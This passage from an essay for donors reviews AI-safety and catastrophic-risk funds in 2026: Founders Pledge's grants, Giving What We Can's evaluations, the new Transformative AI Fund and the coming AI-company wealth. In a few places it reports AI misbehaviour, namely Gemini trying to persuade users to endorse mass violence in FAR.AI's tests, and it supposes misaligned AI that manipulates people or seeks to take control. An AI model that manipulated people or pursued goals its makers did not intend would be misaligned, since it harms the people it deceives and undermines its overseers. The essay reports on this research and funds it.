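| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks between American, Russian and Chinese experts |
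| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $250,000 | Talks on AI policy between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and on AI's effect on biological risks |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | AI and biosecurity expertise for the US government |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on artificial general intelligence |
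| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and a journalist's salary for a year |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on the results of US-China talks about AI |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Unofficial diplomacy on nuclear weapons |

About 59% of the money went to projects mainly about AI or its effect on biological risks, and the rest went to nuclear projects. About 55% of the total paid for diplomacy. No grant funded technical AI safety research.

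The nuclear war grant shows how the heuristics lead to a project. Ruhl concluded that donors had neglected the question of how to limit a war after the first weapon explodes. Founders Pledge then worked with the nuclear expert Jeffrey Lewis, who had commented on drafts of Ruhl's analysis, to design research on that question. Lewis's involvement doesn't give donors an independent opinion of the idea, though it makes sense to hire someone who understands it.

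In 2025 the fund received about $8.3 million, nearly five times what it granted. By the end of the year it had spent only about a third of all the money it had ever received and had almost $7.5 million left. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and Founders Pledge said it expected to spend most of it over the next few quarters. Still, a donor who thinks the next two years are critical may want to ask how soon the fund would spend a new donation.

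### Five grants for frontier AI

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, totaling about $1,165,000, for work on the most advanced AI systems. Members gave $200,000 of that directly, so the fund paid about $965,000, or 13% of the balance it had reported in December.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
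| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 groups working on AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety policies |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

The reasoning, according to Sammy Martin, who researches AI grants for the fund, was that the EU's AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce rules on advanced AI on August 2 but didn't yet have good ways to test for manipulation. Martin added that Google was the only major AI company whose published safety policy treated manipulation as a capability to track.

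In earlier tests, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and reduced how often Gemini complied by more than 50 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence of results for any of the fund's AI grants, because it is a measured change in a widely used model. The evidence is weaker than it could be because no one knows how soon Google would have found the problem itself.

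Apart Research was running a six-month project to give the AI Office usable measures before August. The fund recorded its half of the grant in June, at most two months before the deadline, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. Founders Pledge didn't explain whether the money allowed existing work to finish on time or repaid costs that Apart would have covered anyway.

The EvalEval grant addresses inconsistent test results. Two groups can test the same model and get different scores because they didn't record their testing conditions. The coalition, which has about 400 members, designed a standard format for results, and the US government's AI testing center adopted it. A dashboard that lets regulators compare those results looks worthwhile at $63,000, and donors will easily be able to see whether anyone uses it.

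Martin's case for the other two grants was about coordination. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to break into computer networks on its own, dozens of AI safety organizations had to decide separately how to respond. Future Matters, based in Berlin, runs standing groups where such organizations share information and plan together. This should prevent duplicated work, although it may also lead the 130 organizations involved to make the same mistake.

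CLTR was to run polls, get press coverage and coordinate messages in support of Britain's AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge argued that defending the institute would cost far less than rebuilding it, an example of the advocacy multiplier. It didn't estimate how likely the institute was to close or how much CLTR could change that.

Founders Pledge says it fills gaps that the largest funders can't because they are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular groups. FAR.AI and CLTR received just over half the money, and both already had large commitments from Coefficient Giving. The projects may still have been neglected, since a large foundation may be too slow to meet a regulator's deadline, and polling may suit an independent funder better. But FAR.AI's grant was less than 2% of what the charity had raised the year before, so a skeptical donor would want to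 know why it couldn't pay for such urgent work itself.

### Diplomacy and misaligned AI

The program is based on the assumption that the world can't handle powerful new technologies safely unless the great powers cooperate. It therefore funds unofficial talks in which retired officials and other experts discuss subjects their governments avoid.

The fund's earlier grants followed the same idea. In 2024 it gave the US National Academy of Sciences $429,000 to set up a forum for people who run such talks. It also joined other donors in giving $300,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a project on AI competition between the United States and China. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* reports that another grantee, the Pacific Forum, brought American and Chinese nuclear experts together in person for the first time in five years. Donors can rarely find out whether a meeting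 like this changed an official's mind.

Some donors worry mainly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They might support diplomacy because governments that fear losing a race are less likely to let anyone slow down and fix a dangerous system. But even with a perfect agreement between the United States and China, engineers would still need to work out how to make AI do what they want. Diplomacy makes the most sense for donors who think researchers can solve this problem with enough time. Donors who expect a company to lose control of its AI within two years may doubt that slow, confidential talks can help.

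Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction from misaligned AI is 10% if the two countries race and 6% if they agree to slow down. Counting only people alive today, a $1 million program of talks would save as many expected lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities if it raised the chance of an agreement by one in 1.6 million. Supporters of nearly any serious program could claim that much, so the comparison isn't much help. The donor needs to know whether the same $1 million would reduce the risk more if it were spent on technical research, and Founders Pledge hasn't published an estimate of either effect.

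Some grants may also work against each other. The talks between American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese experts cover export controls, because those countries dominate the production of advanced chips. Cooperation among them could be essential to any effective agreement on AI, but Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to contain China, which could make the fund's US-China talks harder.

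The 2026 grants for testing AI models better suit donors worried about misalignment. Barnes's report lists manipulating people among the ways an AI might try to take control. But FAR.AI's published finding concerns what Gemini does when a user asks it to persuade someone. A model that refuses such requests might still manipulate people for its own reasons, and detecting that would require different tests.

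The fund still supports diplomacy. The latest grants listed on Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page, from October 2026, are $100,000 for talks about AI and nuclear weapons and $150,000 for two projects on conflict in space. A donor who wants all of a gift to go to AI alignment would do better to choose another fund or give directly to a technical group such as FAR.AI.

### What a donor can check without a review

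Giving What We Can doesn't recommend the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund because it hasn't reviewed it, though it has said since 2023 that it wants to. People can still donate to the fund through the platform, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*. Giving What We Can declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund in 2024, but that decision is weak evidence about this fund, because different people make the two funds' grants, and they work in different fields.

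Donors can find out more for themselves about Founders Pledge's grants than about Longview's private funds, because Founders Pledge names the recipients, amounts and purposes of its recent grants, and some of the recipients publish their work. For example, CNAS (2025) credits Founders Pledge with making a report on AI possible. A donor could read that report, try EvalEval's dashboard, or ask the EU's AI Office whether it used the tests that Apart and FAR.AI developed.

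A donor should also ask the fund's managers for unpublished information, starting with the case against their largest grant, any rough model behind that grant, and the best project they rejected. The managers could also say what they expected the August deadline work to achieve, and whether it did. Founders Pledge's advisors already answer such questions for members, and because the fund is public, its managers have good reason to answer other donors too.

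The donor also has reason to check who will make the next decisions. Ruhl was one of the fund's leaders in 2025 and part of 2026, and Libbie Prescott led the wider program in 2025. Ruhl, Prescott and Barnes are not on the program's current team page. It lists Founders Pledge's research director, Matt Lerner, as program lead, along with Martin and a research assistant. Martin joined in 2025, so most of the record before then is other people's work.

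## What donors were offered after both recommended funds closed

Since the LTFF and the ECF closed, Giving What We Can has had no approved fund for AI safety. Its own Risks and Resilience Fund had split its money between the two, so the closures also left it with nowhere to send new donations.

### Where the Risks and Resilience Fund's money went

Giving What We Can had opened the fund because donors often couldn't decide between its top-rated options. According to Giving What We Can's list of transfers, the LTFF and the ECF each received $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03 between October 2024 and July 2026. Including the first two rounds, the total is a little over $2 million at typical exchange rates.

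Longview received its half, $325,155.74, in July 2025, but the LTFF didn't receive its half until December because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This fund has therefore had a delay of several months before.

The money, just over $1 million, equals more than a quarter of all the ECF's grants but only about 3% of what the LTFF gave away in nine years. The Risks and Resilience Fund paid out roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026, so each quarter's delay now holds up about that much.

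### One evaluator ready out of eight

Giving What We Can needs new grantmakers to rely on before it can restart the fund. It had hoped to evaluate several in 2026 and approached eight, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. The researchers were still working on that evaluation in early November and aimed to have results by December.

The nuclear fund tries to make war between the major nuclear powers less likely. It pays for wargames, research on avoiding accidental escalation, and efforts to inform policymakers. Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the field's largest funder decided in 2020 to wind down its work, which halved the money available. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that a recent call for proposals attracted nearly 500 applications. The organizers found more than $68 million in promising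 proposals and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that. As with the LTFF's waiting list in 2023, the gap shows a shortage of money but doesn't measure how much the projects reduce the risk.

For a donor worried about AI, the nuclear fund is a poor substitute. It considers how AI might push leaders into launching weapons too soon, but it doesn't fund research on keeping AI systems under control.

The nuclear fund has two advantages in the evaluation. Two of the four managers Longview Philanthropy lists for the ECF also run the nuclear fund, so Giving What We Can has already examined some of their work. And because both recommended funds have closed, the nuclear fund doesn't have to be better than an existing recommendation.

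If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably get part of the money donated since October, but Giving What We Can doesn't expect to send it everything. It will hold the rest until a wider round of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the TAIF, but the other candidates haven't confirmed. Giving What We Can expects to resume quarterly grants from the second quarter of 2027.

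For many donors, this adds less delay than it seems to, because donations from the last quarter of 2023 also didn't go out until the following quarter. A gift made in December 2026 might reach a grantmaker about three months later than usual, and one made in October might take six to eight months in total.

If no fund passes in 2027, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose grants themselves, with advice from experts, until they find evaluators they trust. This matters to donors deciding whether to give, because the researchers have said they lack expertise in catastrophic risks.

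Giving What We Can still calls the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want their money allocated according to its latest research. That is almost true by definition, but a donor who gives now is relying on unfinished research.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The TAIF is the closest replacement for the LTFF. Lowe Lundin, who runs it full-time, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, another funder of AI safety. When the fund launched, he was hiring a second full-time grantmaker.

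EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000, with a usual minimum of about $10,000. The fund supports technical safety research, AI governance, training and forecasting. A small minority of grants may go to other questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI systems can have experiences. Unlike the LTFF, the fund won't support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved.

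The LTFF's seed grant of about $0.9 million won't last long at that scale. It would pay for six grants of $150,000, or about 21 of the LTFF's average size. The LTFF typically gave away that much in three months.

EA Funds believes that AI safety has plenty of training programs but too few organizations that can hire the people they train. Someone who wants to start an organization usually faces months of uncertain fundraising and could often take a safe job instead. A pilot project can depend on getting a first $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. The TAIF also takes applications from anyone at any time, because it expects many of its best grants to be for ideas it wouldn't have thought of. EA Funds warns that most of the TAIF's grants will achieve little or nothing.

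The fund has promised quarterly reports with figures on its grants and response times, assessments of impact, and explanations of representative decisions. The first is due before the end of 2026, and the fund has asked people to judge it by these reports rather than its launch announcement. If it keeps this promise, its donors will know much more about its reasoning than the LTFF's donors did. Some grantees can stay out of the public database, but the reports' totals will include their grants.

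Giving What We Can didn't transfer the LTFF's approval to the TAIF because the new fund has new managers and a slightly different remit. That was the right decision, since different people will choose the grantees, though the applicants may be similar.

By early 2027 the TAIF will have been open for about six months. Reviewers will be able to read its reasoning and check how quickly it replies, but most of the projects it funds will barely have started. The evaluation could therefore protect donors from a badly run fund, but donors can't learn much from it about what the grants achieve.

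### How much new money is coming

EA Funds argues that donors should give early because far more money is coming and the field isn't ready to use it. It cites the essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), which adds up three sources of AI wealth.

| Source | Ransohoff's calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
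| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Money set aside for charity, partly through the company's matching program | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion. If the owners wanted to give away 10% a year, that would come to $37 billion, compared with the $2 billion that the whole effective giving network moved in 2025. If both companies doubled in value and the owners wanted to give 15%, the figure would exceed $100 billion.

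Some of these numbers have already changed. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion. That is only about a quarter more than Ransohoff's estimate, although the company is worth two-thirds more, because Pollard's figure implies that the founders own about 9% of the company rather than 13%. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at only about $130 billion.

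Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $75 billion at the same valuation. AI safety groups outside the company may receive little of this money. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep much of its safety research in-house and wants the fund to support other kinds of giving, potentially including responses to AI's effects on jobs.

The biggest uncertainty is how quickly the owners will give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor notes that wealthy people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during public campaigns for them to give more. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Ransohoff based her 10% figure on foundations, which typically pay out 5% to 9% a year, and donor-advised funds, which typically pay out 20% to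 25%. But the money in those foundations and funds already belongs to charity, while much of the AI wealth is still in shares that people have only promised to give.

Suppose 5% of the new money goes to reducing catastrophic risks. The effective giving network gave roughly $600 million for this purpose in 2025. Under Ransohoff's lower forecast, that would rise by about $1.9 billion a year, to about four times the current amount. At the historical rate of 1%, it would rise by about $185 million, or a little under a third. Either increase would be large for a small field, but only the first would be much larger than today's donations.

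The money also won't arrive right away. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Giving What We Can expects to finish its evaluations at about the same time.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more giving in future. This is good evidence that the forecast deserves to be taken seriously. EA Funds wants a similar increase for AI safety. However, a malaria charity can spend extra money on nets for places that need them, while an AI safety funder may first have to find people willing to start new organizations.

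### What a six-month wait costs

Giving What We Can thinks that waiting gives donors more confidence than "making a less informed allocation sooner". Suppose a donor can either give $1 now to a fund chosen at random or wait six months for an evaluation and then give to the fund the evaluators recommend. The table shows how much better the recommended fund has to be for waiting to do more good, assuming that doubling the field's funding halves the value of the next dollar.

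| What happens during the wait | Value of $1 after six months | How much better the evaluated fund must be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | Any improvement is enough |
| Research loses value at 20% a year, as in the Center for AI Safety's models | $0.89 | 12% |
| The field's funding grows by a third | $0.75 | 33% |
| The field's funding quadruples | $0.25 | 300% |
| The field's funding halves | $2.00 | It can be half as good |

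Suppose one of two funds is twice as good as the other. An evaluation that always finds the better fund does 33% more good than choosing at random, and one that is right three-quarters of the time does 17% more. The less reliable evaluation would still justify the wait in the second row, but even the perfect one would only break even in the third. The gain could be smaller still, since Giving What We Can reviewed the LTFF and the ECF and couldn't tell which was better.

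The first two rows seem the best guide to this delay, because most employees' shares will stay locked up until it is nearly over. On that basis, waiting is reasonable. The outcome in the last row is also a real possibility, as the collapse of FTX showed. Anyone who had saved money until the following summer could have funded grants that the LTFF put on hold.

But the table leaves out EA Funds' main argument, which is that small grants now create organizations that can use large donations later. Suppose $250,000 pays for ten $25,000 grants, and one of the projects grows into an organization that can spend $1 million a year of the new money well. If it starts six months late, it misses $500,000 of useful spending. The delay costs the equivalent of $100,000 if the new donors' next choice would have been 80% as good, and the full $500,000, twice the original grants, if they would have wasted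 the money.

The LessWrong post *we need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that seeding matters more than scaling, because current grants will determine what others can expand later. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned in December 2025 that if large sums would reach his favorite charities the following year, his own dollars were worth more before then.

How quickly the TAIF spends its seed grant partly determines whether a delay at the Risks and Resilience Fund slows any projects. If some of the grant is left in spring 2027, an extra $200,000 in January wouldn't have started any project sooner. If it runs out by January, good applicants may give up or take other jobs. Donors can ask the TAIF how much it has left.

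Giving What We Can could have sent part of the balance to the TAIF and still reviewed that fund in 2027, since it doesn't have to hold money to carry out its evaluations. But it would then have been relying on a fund it hadn't checked, which it stopped doing in 2023. Instead, it tells donors who want their money used sooner to consider giving directly to the TAIF or another unreviewed fund.

### Who advises donors from AI companies

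About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation matching. Most are busy and know little about charities. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* named four organizations in a good position to advise them: Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. All four were already advising donors or making grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which used to work almost entirely for Moskovitz and Tuna, now invites anyone giving more than $250,000 a year to join its funds.

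Coefficient Giving has unusually close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but didn't name the nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei.

The other advisors aren't fully separate from Coefficient Giving either, since it pays a large part of Longview's costs. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

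Coefficient Giving has recognized the danger. In October 2025 it called for more funders to "correct our blind spots". Transformer notes that this won't happen if Anthropic's employees leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he expected the organization to grow but not to dominate.

The donors have their own conflict of interest. Much of their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, and some AI safety groups test the company's models or want governments to restrict it. Transformer expected little of the money to go to groups that want to halt or slow AI development, such as PauseAI.

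Charities also differ in whose money they accept. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it is usually stricter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

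This gives ordinary donors an advantage. A teacher's $1,000 can support a group that refuses an AI executive's money, or one the executive would never choose. Large foundations already fund some of these groups, including METR, so the teacher should still ask what an extra donation would pay for.

### What an ordinary donor can choose

The table lists the main options in late 2026.

| Option | What it supports | Who has checked it |
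|---|---|---|
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Catastrophic risks; recipients not yet chosen | Giving What We Can will choose recipients after its evaluations |
| Transformative AI Fund | New AI safety projects | Giving What We Can plans a review in early 2027 |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | AI testing, policy and diplomacy, and nuclear risks | Giving What We Can lists it but hasn't reviewed it |
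| Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Preventing nuclear war | Giving What We Can began a review in 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund | Funds for health, animals and catastrophic risks | Rethink Priorities compares the funds with its own model |
| Charities that Founders Pledge has recommended, such as FAR.AI | Technical research or policy | Founders Pledge, mostly in 2023 and 2024 |
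| Projects on Manifund | Mostly small projects | Individual grantmakers, who publish their reasons |

People who can give more than $100,000 have another option in Longview's private Frontier AI Fund.

The TAIF is the obvious choice for donors who would have given to the LTFF because it backed unknown people with small projects. Manifund is similar but publishes more detail. It gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. Donors can read the reasoning behind each grant before deciding whether to support similar work.

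Founders Pledge has the longest public list of recent grants among the unreviewed funds that support AI work. It has also offered to double donations during the giving season. A donor should ask whether the matching money would go to charity anyway before choosing the fund for the match.

US donors can also give to political campaigns. The LessWrong post argues that small donors matter more there, because even rich donors can't make a direct contribution of more than $7,000. These gifts aren't charitable donations, and none of the evaluators' reviews cover them.

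National fundraising organizations face the same shortage of reviewed funds. According to Moore, they raised about $64 million in 2025, more than half of it through Effektiv Spenden in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Many are too small to investigate AI grantmakers themselves. Those that relied on Giving What We Can's reviews can now hold their donors' money, stop offering AI safety for a while, or recommend a fund that nobody has reviewed for them. The last option would get money to projects soonest, but it would return them to the practice that caused the StrongMinds dispute.
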